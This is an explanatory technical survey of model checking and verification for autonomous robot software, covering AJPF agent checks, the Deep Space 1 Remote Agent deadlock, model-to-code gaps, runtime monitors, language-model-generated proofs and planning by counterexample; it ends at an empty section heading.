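AJPF runs the agent inside two other programs. The first is an interpreter, written in Java, that executes the Gwendolen plans. The second is the virtual machine of Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. This virtual machine executes Java instructions like an ordinary one, but it can also save the program's complete state and return to it later.

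Suppose an engineer wants to check that whenever the aircraft agent believes a collision is possible, it eventually evades:

□(B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade))

1. AJPF builds the Büchi automaton for the negated property and lists the facts it needs. Here these are whether the agent believes "collision" and whether its last action was "evade".
2. The interpreter runs the agent for one reasoning cycle, in which the agent takes in new information, selects a plan and acts on it.
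3. When the agent asks for perceptions, a Java class that stands in for the world decides at random whether to report a collision. JPF saves the state at this point, follows one answer, and later returns to follow the other.
4. At the end of the cycle, AJPF looks up the listed facts and pairs the program's state with a state of the automaton.
5. If the program reaches a state that JPF has already explored, JPF goes back to the last choice with an untried option. If AJPF finds a loop through an accepting pair, it reports the run as a counterexample.

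With unrestricted inputs, these runs include the one in which the collision report arrives before the agent believes it is airborne.

To reduce the number of states in AJPF, Dennis and colleagues mark some stretches of the interpreter's code as atomic, so JPF doesn't save states within them. They also tell JPF to ignore data such as counters when it compares states, because otherwise a loop in the agent's behaviour would look like an endless series of new states. These measures are safe only if the ignored details don't affect the agent's behaviour. AJPF usually checks the property only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it could miss a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle.

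Program model checking is still slow. AJPF's largest check of the satellite agent covered about 3.5 states per second, while SPIN covered more than 20,000 per second on the first Care-O-bot model. The computers and models were different, but such a gap arises mainly because AJPF has to run a lot of Java code to get from one state to the next.

### The satellite agent

Dennis and colleagues wrote the agent for a satellite control project, before they planned to verify it. They tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke parts of the satellite at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites, which they could push off course by hand. When they later model checked the agent, they still found the unhandled thruster failures described above.

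This is good evidence that model checking can find faults that testing has missed, but weaker evidence that the method works on any existing robot software, because the agent was already written in Gwendolen and its design made the inputs easy to list. A separate program, called the abstraction engine, converts sensor readings into beliefs, and the researchers could find every belief it might send by reading its code. There were four kinds: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, that a thruster is using a certain fuel line, and that a route to a position is available. Another program generated the route names, but the agent only passed them on, so the researchers could replace them all with the single name "plan".

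The table gives a selection of the results. The "eventually" properties also rely on assumptions, for example that the satellite's moves succeed.

| Property | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It eventually believes this, or believes a thruster is broken | Any of three | 16,609 | 78 min 42 s |
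| It eventually believes it is holding its position, if repairs work | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A follower reports that it is in position only if it believes so | None | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| The leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line | None | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the left position | None | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| After a square formation, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | None | 3,333 | 65 min 21 s |

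The researchers wanted to check the third property with all three thrusters able to fail. Each thruster would have added two more assumptions to the formula, and the formula's automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. They therefore allowed only one thruster to fail, and they state this restriction clearly in their results.

Checking the real program doesn't protect against a badly written property. Dennis and colleagues also report that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. As printed, their formula rules out only assigning one satellite to the left, middle and right together, so a leader that assigned one to just the left and the middle would pass.

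### The cruise-control agent

The cruise-control study connects an agent to an existing proof about physical motion. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had used KeYmaera to prove that cars don't collide if they follow certain rules, including accelerating only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also has a goal, to drive at the speed limit, and responds to the driver's pedals. They then needed to show that these additions didn't make it break the rules. The main property was

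□(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

which means that the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. A second agent changes lanes, and normally keeps left and overtakes on the right, as the UK Highway Code requires. For that agent they proved that it moves left or right only when it believes that side is safe. Both agents passed. The study reports no faults in them and gives no states or times for these checks.

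Dennis's keynote paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, reports results for a property described earlier, that the car eventually brakes unless it becomes safe to accelerate again. With unrestricted inputs, AJPF covered 4,906 states in 32 minutes. Assumptions about the driver reduced this to 1,677 states and just over 8 minutes, a slightly larger reduction than Ferrando and colleagues measured.

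### Extracting a model for another checker

AJPF spends most of its time running Java code to build the state graph, and it normally rebuilds the graph for every property. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis and colleagues have AJPF build the graph once and save it as a model for another checker. Each state in the saved model is a number with a list of facts, such as whether the agent holds a certain belief.

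They tested this on a satellite leader, with SPIN as the second checker. The first property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. The others were the same property under more and more assumptions. They all follow from the first, so checking them compares the tools' speed but proves nothing more about the agent.

| Assumptions in the formula | AJPF alone | AJPF, then SPIN | Time spent in SPIN |
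|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 9 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 29 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 5 | Crashed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, the second checker saves almost no time. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier version of the study by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, reported that checking time with four assumptions fell slightly, from 9 minutes 22 seconds to 8 minutes 37 seconds. But the method let the researchers check the last property, for which AJPF couldn't build the automaton.

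The gain is much larger when an engineer reuses the model. Checking the first five properties separately with AJPF takes about 80 minutes, based on the figures in the table. Building the model for the fifth property and checking all five on it with SPIN should take about 23 minutes. However, the saved model contains only the facts the engineer asked for, so AJPF has to build the model again if a later property mentions another belief.

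Saving a complete model also has drawbacks. When AJPF checks that an event eventually happens, it can stop following a run once the event occurs, but a model used to check several properties has to include the rest of the run. A certification authority might also require evidence that both tools are reliable, even though SPIN's search has been used and developed far more than AJPF's.

AJPF can also produce models for PRISM, the probabilistic checker. The researchers wrote a Java class that records the probability of each random choice, and used it to give the three-plan aircraft agent a radar that is 90 percent reliable. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades whenever a collision is possible. This is the radar's reliability, so the calculation mainly tests the translation. In a more informative example from the earlier paper, a navigation program may also send the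 aircraft commands to land or change its heading, and the probability of evading when a collision was possible fell to 0.3.

### A checked agent beside an unchecked controller

A robot's navigation software is usually too large and too dependent on estimates for this kind of check. In Safe-ROS, Benjumea and colleagues leave that software unchecked and add a small agent that can overrule it. Their robot inspects a nuclear waste store, and the hazard is getting too close to an obstacle. The robot navigates with standard packages for ROS, a widely used framework that passes messages between a robot's programs.

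A Java program reads the distances measured by the robot's laser scanner. If the smallest is under 5 cm, it gives the agent the belief "too_close". The agent has one plan:

```
+too_close : {true} ← stop_moving, +stopped
```

The command "stop_moving" sends a stop signal to a Python program that sits between the navigation software and the wheels. The program normally passes on the navigation software's speed commands, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

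AJPF verified the property

□(B(agent, too_close) → ◇B(agent, stopped))

This is much weaker than the original requirement, which was that the robot stop "immediately". AJPF can't express time limits, so the researchers used "eventually". The agent also adds its own belief "stopped" just after ordering the stop, so the property can hold while the wheels are still turning.

In the printed check, the Java class that stands in for the world randomly supplies the belief "stopped" but never supplies "too_close". If the researchers used the code as printed, the agent never believed it was too close to anything, so the property passed vacuously and would have passed even without the agent's only plan. Checking □¬B(agent, too_close) would reveal this, because that property should fail but would pass. To fix the check, the class only needs to supply "too_close" at random too.

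For the Python program, the researchers wrote a model in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier for proving that code meets stated conditions. They proved that the model outputs zero speed if a stop has been requested and otherwise passes on the speed command unchanged. But they write that the real program lets the robot move again when no new stop signals arrive, whereas the model keeps it stopped until a message cancels the stop. The model also sends the zero speed only in reply to the next speed command, so it would send nothing if the navigation software froze.

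The researchers then tested the whole system in simulation and on an AgileX Scout Mini robot in a laboratory. The robot had to visit three points and return. In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep it further from obstacles, and the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They don't report the number of runs, the robot's speed or its stopping distances. Even so, these tests are better evidence that the agent reacts to obstacles than the AJPF result is.

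Benjumea and colleagues present the system as a prototype. The agent and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, so one failure could disable both. The researchers want to separate them in a final version. They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.

### What the engineer still has to trust

Even when AJPF checks the agent's own code, the result depends on other software:

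| Software | What happens to it during the check | A fault the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen interpreter | AJPF runs a version built for checking | The robot uses another interpreter that behaves differently |
| Java virtual machine | JPF's version replaces the ordinary one | The ordinary one has a bug |
| Code outside Java, such as motor control | A Java substitute replaces it | The real command fails in a way the substitute doesn't allow |
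| Code that turns sensor data into beliefs | Random beliefs replace it | A threshold is wrong |
| Middleware and operating system | The check leaves them out | A message arrives late or not at all |
| AJPF itself | It carries out the check | A bug makes it skip some runs |

AJPF also partly checks the interpreter, because it runs it along with the agent. If a bug in the interpreter makes the agent choose the wrong plan, the check may return a counterexample. This helps only if the robot uses the same interpreter. AJPF can check programs in several BDI languages, but each needs an interpreter built for checking, and Dennis and colleagues note that a language's standard interpreter is often faster and easier to use. An engineer who checks with one and deploys with the other has to trust that they behave alike. In their 2011 paper on AJPF, they say that they had not proved such an equivalence,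 though they thought it feasible.

Java code can also need a substitute during a check. In the aircraft example, the class for random choices normally draws a random number. During a check, JPF intercepts the call and runs other code that tries each option in turn. If that code left out an option, AJPF would never explore the runs that follow from it.

The conversion of sensor data into beliefs can be as important to safety as the agent's plans. The cruise-control agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, but other software calculates whether it is. The safe-distance formula printed by Dennis and colleagues leaves out the distance the following car covers at its current speed during its reaction time. At 30 metres per second with a one-second reaction time, the result is at least 30 metres too short. The mistake may be only in the paper, but if it were in the software, the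 agent would still pass every check, because AJPF supplies the belief "safe" at random and never runs the calculation.

Outgoing messages can also fail. In Safe-ROS, the stop signal travels over a network connection from the agent's Java program to ROS. If the signal is lost, the agent believes the robot has stopped, but the robot keeps moving.

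## Keeping the verified model and the deployed code in agreement

AJPF can check a robot's own program only if it is written in one of a few agent languages. Most robot software is in general-purpose languages such as C++ and Python, so engineers usually check a separate model. NASA learned how the model and the code can differ in 1999, two years after a check that its programmers had praised.

### The Remote Agent

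The Remote Agent was a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999. Its planner turned goals into plans, its executive carried out the plans, and its Livingstone component diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the executive with SPIN in April and May 1997, during its development.

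The executive runs many tasks at once, and they can conflict. For example, one may need the camera on while another needs it off. Each task therefore has to lock the condition it needs in a shared table before it starts. A background program called the daemon compares this table with a database of what is true on board. If a locked condition stops being true, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

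The researchers rewrote these operations by hand, turning about 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line SPIN model with only a few tasks. The modelling took 12 person-weeks and the checking took about one week. A typical search lasted between half a second and 20 seconds.

They checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one only made the program repeat some work. All five were also in the LISP code, and the executive's programmers said they would probably not have found them otherwise.

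### The deadlock in flight

One of the five errors was in the daemon. After comparing the table with the database, the daemon checks an event counter and, if nothing has changed in the meantime, goes to sleep until the next event. If a condition breaks between these last two steps, the daemon misses the event. The researchers suggested putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

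An error of the same form stopped the Remote Agent in space. It took control on the morning of 17 May 1999, and about 20 hours later it failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the flight team's account by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that by late afternoon on 18 May the team had traced the problem to two threads (parts of a program that take turns on the processor) in the executive that were waiting for each other.

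Each thread ran a loop. It compared its own saved count with an event's counter and, if they were equal, waited for the event. It then saved the new count and signalled a different event to wake the other thread. Suppose the first thread's saved count is 4 and the counter for event A is also 4:

| Step | First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 4 with 4 and decides to wait for event A | Is still working |
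| 2 | Loses the processor before it starts waiting | Signals event A, which raises the counter to 5 but wakes nobody |
| 3 | Still has no processor time | Finds no new event B and starts waiting for it |
| 4 | Resumes and starts waiting for event A | Keeps waiting for event B |

Only the first thread can signal event B, and only the second can signal event A, so both wait forever. If event A had come slightly earlier, the first thread would have found 5 instead of 4 and carried on, and if it had come slightly later, the signal would have woken the thread. The error needed a switch between threads at exactly the wrong moment, which hadn't happened in more than 300 hours of system tests. Nayak and colleagues say the threads had run this race thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. A model checker tries a switch at every point, however unlikely the switch is.

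The engineers ended the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives met, and completed the rest in a six-hour run that Friday. They had also written a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it to the spacecraft because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their 1997 check didn't prevent this. They had set out to evaluate model checking, not to validate the Remote Agent, so they lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. The faulty code was also written after the check had ended. Once the daemon's wait turned out to be wrong, searching the executive for other waits of the same form would have taken less work than checking all of it, but somebody would have had to repeat the search whenever new code was added.

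### A weekend with the faulty code

On the Friday after the deadlock, the Ames researchers obtained the executive's source code and tried to find the error without help from the flight team. They knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday it gave them to a second group without saying what it suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, which then translated Java into SPIN's language, reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

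The weekend showed that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a short piece of code. It is weaker evidence that the researchers would have found the error before the flight, because they knew roughly what had gone wrong, people chose the 700 lines, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The flight team had also found the cause within a day, using data from the spacecraft.

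In 1997, Havelund and colleagues made no formal attempt to show that their simplifications preserved errors, and they write that they may have lost some. Their Java model has a similar weakness. To keep it finite, they let the event counter take only the values 0, 1 and 2 before it starts again. If exactly three events arrive between two comparisons, the counter returns to its old value, so the thread in the model waits when the real thread would detect the change and continue. Because the model replaces a possible run with an impossible one, it could in principle both miss faults and raise false alarms. The deadlock they found needs only one event, so it doesn't depend on the counter restarting.

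They later built a tool that automates predicate abstraction, replacing the counters with facts such as "the saved count equals the event's counter". An automatic prover checks each step, so the result no longer depends on a person's judgement about what is safe to leave out.

### Where the model and the code can differ

The Remote Agent's history contains four kinds of gap between a model and the code it represents:

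| Gap | Example from the Remote Agent |
|---|---|
| Code outside the model | The 1997 model covered the lock table and left out most of the executive |
| Code that changes later | Programmers wrote the faulty loop after the check |
| Detail that the modeller leaves out | The models had few tasks and, in 1999, a counter with three values |
| Translation mistakes | People rewrote LISP by hand for SPIN and in Java |

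Translation mistakes are easy to overlook because two versions of a loop can look the same. In the LISP that Havelund and colleagues print, the thread signals the other thread only if the count has changed or the wait returns "true". In their Java version, it signals after every wait. The two agree as long as the wait always returns "true", but if it could end otherwise, the Java thread would send a signal that the real LISP thread doesn't.

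Data can also differ between testing and deployment. When the Remote Agent made its first plan in space, its planner searched in a different order from the one the team had seen on the ground. Nayak and colleagues traced this to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the ground computer. The planner still produced a plan, but for a problem it had never been given before.

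Late changes are hard to avoid. As the flight approached, a board of senior team members had to approve every fix to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have changed a system that had already been through several rounds of tests, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test computers. Repeating a model check is much faster than repeating such tests, provided somebody has updated the model. In 1997, building the model took 12 times as long as checking it, so most later remedies try to automate the modelling.

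### Translating the program automatically

In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan use software, rather than hand translation, to turn a robot's program into a model for SMV, a symbolic model checker. They chose two specialised languages because general-purpose ones were too hard to translate automatically.

Engineers use the first language to describe hardware to Livingstone, listing each component's modes and what makes it change from one to another. For example, a switch that is off and receives the command "on" will next be either on or broken. The translator turns each rule into a transition, and the engineer can ask for standard checks, such as whether the component can reach every mode and whether two rules ever conflict.

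The translator handled the full description of Deep Space 1, several thousand lines long, and exposed several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. It found more serious bugs in the little-tested descriptions of two mobile robots' drive systems. Some modes could never occur, for example because they contradicted every mode of another component. These checks show whether a description is consistent, but not whether the real hardware behaves as described.

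The second language, TDL, describes how a robot's tasks divide into subtasks and which tasks must wait for others. The results for TDL are more limited, because Simmons and colleagues had tried the translator only on small examples, and it couldn't handle loops, recursion or times in seconds. The sample TDL program in their paper, which sends a group of robots to their positions, creates its subtasks in loops, so the translator couldn't have processed it as printed. In the translated models, every task also takes a finite time, so no run of a model includes a robot waiting forever at a locked door.

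An automatic translation still relies on the translator and the program that will interpret the robot's code being correct. Simmons and colleagues leave checking the interpreter to its designers, as most programmers do with a compiler. This is riskier for Livingstone than for a well-known compiler because, they say, it is difficult to understand exactly how Livingstone works. A translator based on a wrong understanding would make the same mistake in every model.

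### Extracting models from C

Flight software is usually written in C, which is harder to translate into a model than a specialised language because it has fewer restrictions. A model extractor for C keeps the branches and loops of the source code. The engineer supplies rules for which statements to keep, simplify or drop, and can reuse them when the code changes, so a new model takes little work. Glück and Holzmann (2002), in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, used this approach for Deep Space 1's flight software because testing such software requires a large and costly set of scenarios.

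Extraction handles later changes to the code well, but a mistake in an extraction rule, such as dropping a statement that matters, will recur in every later model.

Automatic model extraction can also fail altogether. In *Putting Flight Software Through the Paces with Testing, Model Checking, and Constraint-Solving*, Groce, Holzmann and colleagues tried several tools on file systems for NASA spacecraft. They began with a 50-line function that tidies up file names. BLAST and MAGIC, two tools that build simplified models from C, either couldn't extract a model or couldn't reach an answer. CBMC, a bounded model checker, proved the properties for names of up to six characters and timed out on longer ones.

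The researchers then had SPIN run the C code itself. SPIN picks the inputs and function calls, runs the code, then restores the program's memory so it can try another choice, much as JPF does with Java. With the alphabet reduced to the special characters and one ordinary character, this method covered much longer names than CBMC could. The team later used it for all its file-system testing on the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

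Running the code directly avoids translating it into a model, but gives up complete coverage for large programs. Groce and colleagues call most of their work closer to systematic testing than to traditional model checking, since they didn't expect to reach every state. On one storage module, their approach found only one interesting error that random testing had missed. They warn that their experience may not be typical, and the team included Holzmann, who wrote SPIN, so it had more expertise with the tool than most engineers would. Extraction tools have had many years to improve since then, but they had difficulty with code that handles complicated data structures, which is common in robots.

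### Generating the code from the model

An engineer can also start with the model and have software generate the code from it. RoboChart is a notation for drawing a robot's decision software as state machines, which are diagrams of states connected by arrows. *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart* (Li, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that turns a single RoboChart design into both a mathematical model for a model checker and C++ code for the robot.

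One of their simple designs is for a robot that avoids obstacles. It lists what the robot provides to the software: an event called "obstacle", which reports whether something is on the left or the right, and an operation called "Move", which sets speed and rate of turn. The state machine determines when to call "Move". If a check fails, the engineer changes the diagram and generates both the model and the code again, so nobody has to edit the code by hand.

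Li and colleagues used the tool to build a controller for a robot that explores its surroundings, and ran the generated code in simulation and on two kinds of physical robot. They recorded sequences of events from the simulations and used a model checker to confirm that the mathematical model allows them, but they had not proved that the code generator is correct. The check is useful evidence about those runs, but they would probably not reveal a fault in the generator that affects only a rare combination of events.

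The engineer also has to trust the code that connects the design to a particular robot. If that code swaps left and right when it passes on the positions of obstacles, the generated controller will turn towards them, even though every property of the design still holds. The generated code also stays in agreement with the design only if programmers don't edit it by hand, since even a quick fix to the C++ changes the code after the check.

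The GenoM researchers run the formal model itself as a drone's flight controller. This removes the need for a separate code generator, but the program that runs the model then has to be correct.

### Modelling a ROS 2 system

ROS 2, the current version of ROS, divides a robot's software into nodes, which are separate programs that exchange messages. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) criticise RoboChart because its generated code doesn't use ROS and it is unclear how to express ROS 2 nodes, maps and planned paths in it. They use Timed Rebeca, a modelling language whose programs also consist of separate objects that exchange messages, so each ROS 2 node becomes one object in the model.

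Their example has five square robots, 40 cm wide, that cross a room full of obstacles. The model divides the room into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and a robot jumps from cell to cell instead of moving smoothly. To keep this from hiding collisions, Trinh and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Small cells:** a cell must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, or about 28 cm. Theirs are 25.5 cm wide. A diagonal jump is then 36 cm, which is less than the robot's length, so the places it occupies before and after the jump overlap.
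- **Limited speed:** crossing a cell must take longer than two laser scans. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, the limit is 0.255 m / 0.2 s, or 1.275 metres per second. With a scan every 140 milliseconds, it is 0.91.
- **Early stopping:** a robot must stop for obstacles at a distance greater than one cell. They use 30 cm.

They wrote matching ROS 2 code by hand and compared the two on six configurations, running the code five times on each:

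| Robot speeds (m/s) | Time between scans | Result of the model check | Code runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 100 ms | Passed | 0 of 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 ms | Passed | 0 of 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 100 ms | Passed | 0 of 5 |
| All 0.9 | 140 ms | Collision | 3 of 5 |
| All 0.5, with equal waiting times | 100 ms | Collision | 2 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 140 ms | Collision | 5 of 5 |

The rows with two and three failures are the most informative. They meet all three conditions, and the model check found collisions that occurred in only some runs of the code. A single run of the configuration with equal waiting times would have had a good chance of showing no problem.

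The passes are harder to interpret. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent, so they add little to the model check. In the last row, one robot drives at 1.0 metre per second, above the limit of 0.91. The researchers' own conditions imply that the model doesn't reliably represent the code at that speed, so the match in that row is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

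The model and the code also agree partly because of how they were built. Trinh and colleagues adjusted the model until it behaved like the code in selected scenarios, and they don't say whether these included any of the six. The model and the code also use the same path-finding method and the same rule for detecting a collision. The code ran only in simulation, with computed laser readings, so no row compares the model with a physical robot. If a real robot's wheels slip or its laser misses a glass door, the model and the code will be wrong in the same way.

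The properties also need care. Trinh and colleagues want all robots to reach their destinations eventually, but their formula requires only that they do so in at least one run. Their published properties file also contains an assertion that ends the search as soon as all five robots have arrived. They write that the passing searches covered every reachable state, but if this assertion was active, the search could have ended before it reached a collision in another run.

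They acknowledge that keeping the two versions consistent by hand is error-prone and that they confirmed the match only by spot checks. They plan to generate both from a common description. The method would also have to handle larger systems. A check of ten robots produced 434,615 states, and their laptop ran out of memory with more robots or longer paths.

### Monitoring the robot against its model

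A runtime monitor can compare the model with the code on the robot, even if somebody changed that code after the check. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) monitor a simulated rover that measures radiation at five points in a nuclear waste store. Their model is in CSP, a notation that describes a system by the order in which events can happen. The model lets the rover continue after a "green" reading, but requires it to return to the entrance and abort the mission after an "orange" or "red" one.

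The monitor first checks whether the model allows the latest event. For example, if the rover gets a red reading and then drives to the next point, the monitor rejects that move because the model does not allow it. If the event is allowed, the monitor checks an LTL property against every way the model could continue. If the property holds in all of them, the monitor reports that it is certain to hold. If it fails in all of them, the monitor reports that it is certain to fail. Otherwise, the monitor reports that the outcome is still open.

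After a red reading, for example, every continuation in the model ends in an aborted mission, so two events before the rover aborted, the monitor reported that the mission could no longer succeed. This could give an operator time to make a new plan. Ferrando and colleagues also report a gain of eight events for the property that the rover visits all five points, but little of that gain comes from prediction. The monitor reached its verdict when the rover went to the last point. The rover had then met the requirement, so an ordinary monitor could have reached the same verdict at that moment. The eight events are those that remained before the mission officially ended.

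On the rover, both stages together took about 1.8 milliseconds per event. Prediction was much slower on larger models. With an artificial model of 200 states, it took about 0.7 seconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. The simpler stage, which only checks whether an event is allowed, still took under a millisecond, so a robot with a large model could use that stage alone.

A monitor of this kind would probably have missed the Remote Agent's deadlock. Two threads that wait for each other produce no events, and a sequence of allowed events is still allowed if it stops. Prediction could also mislead the operator. If every continuation in the model includes an order to end the thrust, the monitor will report that the thrust is certain to end while the real executive is stuck. Ferrando and colleagues state that the monitor's verdicts depend on the model and don't predict failures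 outside it. To detect a deadlock, an engineer would have to add a deadline for the next event.

The monitor also depends on accurate reports of events. In one mode it ignores any kind of event that the model doesn't mention, so new code could introduce a new action without causing an alarm. It only reports departures from the model, and having it stop the robot is future work.

### Proofs about code written by language models

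The most direct way to remove the gap between the model and the code is to prove properties of the code that the processor runs. Until recently, this took too much labour for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a verified C compiler, and about 20 for seL4, a verified operating system kernel.

Language models have changed how much work this takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler or on a person's reading of the source. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при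 помощи AI* (2026), they run to about 180 million lines for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Rocq rejects any proof with a mistake in it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

Each proof started from a fuzz test, a small program that feeds a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal statements and proved them for all inputs up to a size limit, instead of a random sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, using a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Each proof shows that the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library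 that reads XML files.

Robots use many libraries of this kind to read configuration files or unpack data, and a crash in one can stop a robot mid-task. Proofs like these could rule out such crashes. They would also suit code that changes often, since a language model can attempt a new proof after each change, and Rocq rejects an old proof that no longer fits the code. The existing proofs cover RISC-V code, so robots with Arm or x86 processors would need new ones.

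The proofs don't show that a robot makes good decisions. A drone's code can be free of memory errors and still let it take off with an empty battery. One proof in the project went beyond ruling out crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that format. A robot's mission usually has no such precise standard, so someone would first have to write the properties to be proved.

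The same method could probably verify simple safety properties of a robot's decision code. An engineer could write a test program that passes any combination of inputs to the toy drone's policy and asserts that the policy never orders take-off when the battery is below the threshold. A proof that the assertion never fails would cover the compiled policy, with no separate model to maintain. Proving that a drone with a low battery eventually lands is harder, because that property concerns many decision cycles and what the drone does between them. The test programs in Anthropic's project are also single-threaded, so proofs of this kind would not have covered the Remote Agent's deadlock, which involved two threads.

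## Using a model checker to produce and check mission plans

The agents in the previous sections choose actions using rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Many robots instead have a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions for each new goal. The planner relies on a domain description, which lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires, and its effects. An executive then carries out the plan.

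### Four things to check

An engineer can check the description, the planner, a single plan or the executive, and a pass means something different for each.

| Object of the check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description | No plan that fits the description breaks the property | Whether real actions have the described effects, and whether the planner follows the description |
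| Planning algorithm | Every plan it returns fits the description | Mistakes in the description |
| One finished plan | In the model, this plan reaches the goal and breaks no rule | All other plans, and events that the model leaves out |
| Executive | It carries out plans in the right order and reacts to failures as specified | Whether the plan was any good |

Suppose a drone's domain description leaves out the battery charge that flying uses. A correct planner may then choose a route that the drone can't finish, the plan will pass a check against the same description, and a correct executive will carry it out. The property "the battery never runs out" would also hold for the description, because nothing in it drains the battery. An engineer could catch the omission with the earlier test for vacuous passes, by checking the property "the battery never gets low", which should fail but would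 pass.

In 1998, NASA researchers John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund tried model checking domain descriptions for the kind of planner that flew in the Remote Agent a year later. They translated the descriptions into the languages of the model checkers SPIN, SMV and Murphi. They tentatively concluded that model checking can find faults that engineers might not easily notice when they generate test plans. This is plausible because a test plan uses only the parts of the description that the planner needed to reach that plan's goal.

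The planning algorithm is usually harder to check than the domain description, because it is a large search program that uses many shortcuts. When the Remote Agent's planner searched in an unexpected order in space, a property proved of its domain description would still have held, since such a property covers every plan that fits the description. But the proof wouldn't have shown that the planner would find a plan in time.

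### A counterexample as a plan

A model checker can also replace the planning algorithm. The engineer gives the checker the claim that the robot never reaches its goal, written □¬goal, and the checker searches for a run that violates it. Any such run reaches the goal, so its actions form a plan. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach to 1990s work by Fausto Giunchiglia, Paolo Traverso and others.

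Suppose a wheel loader has to dig stones from a pile, unload them at a crusher and return to its depot. The direct track from the pile to the crusher is rough and slow.

| Move or task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Between depot and pile | 4 |
| Between depot and crusher | 3 |
| Between pile and crusher | 9 |
| Dig | 3 |
| Unload | 2 |

The engineer checks □¬(load delivered ∧ at depot). A checker that looks for the counterexample with the fewest steps returns a five-step plan that takes 21 minutes: drive to the pile, dig, take the rough track to the crusher, unload and drive to the depot. A checker that can minimise time, such as UPPAAL, returns a six-step plan that goes from the pile to the crusher through the depot and takes 19 minutes.

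To set a deadline of 20 minutes, the engineer adds "and the time is at most 20" to the goal, and the checker returns the second plan. With a deadline of 18 minutes, the claim holds, so no plan in the model is fast enough. A planner that relies on shortcuts could fail to find a plan without proving that none exists.

The plan is correct only for the outcomes in the run the checker found. Suppose digging can take anywhere from three to six minutes. The checker treats the duration as one more choice and can pick three, so it still returns the 19-minute plan for the 20-minute deadline. If digging takes six minutes, the loader gets back after 22. Similarly, if the bucket sometimes comes up empty, the checker will return a run in which it comes up full. Trying every outcome exposes faults when an engineer checks a finished agent, but in a search for a plan it lets the checker pick whichever outcome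 helps the robot.

One remedy is a second check that fixes the plan's actions and tests whether every run that follows them succeeds. For the loader, this check would fail with a deadline of 20 minutes and pass with 22. Another remedy is to treat planning as a game against the environment. The checker then looks for a strategy that gives the robot's next action for every outcome, such as digging again if the bucket is empty. If the bucket can come up empty every time, no strategy guarantees a delivery, and the engineer must assume that a dig eventually succeeds or work with probabilities instead. Neither remedy covers events missing from the model, such as a rockfall on the road.

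### Wheel loaders in a quarry

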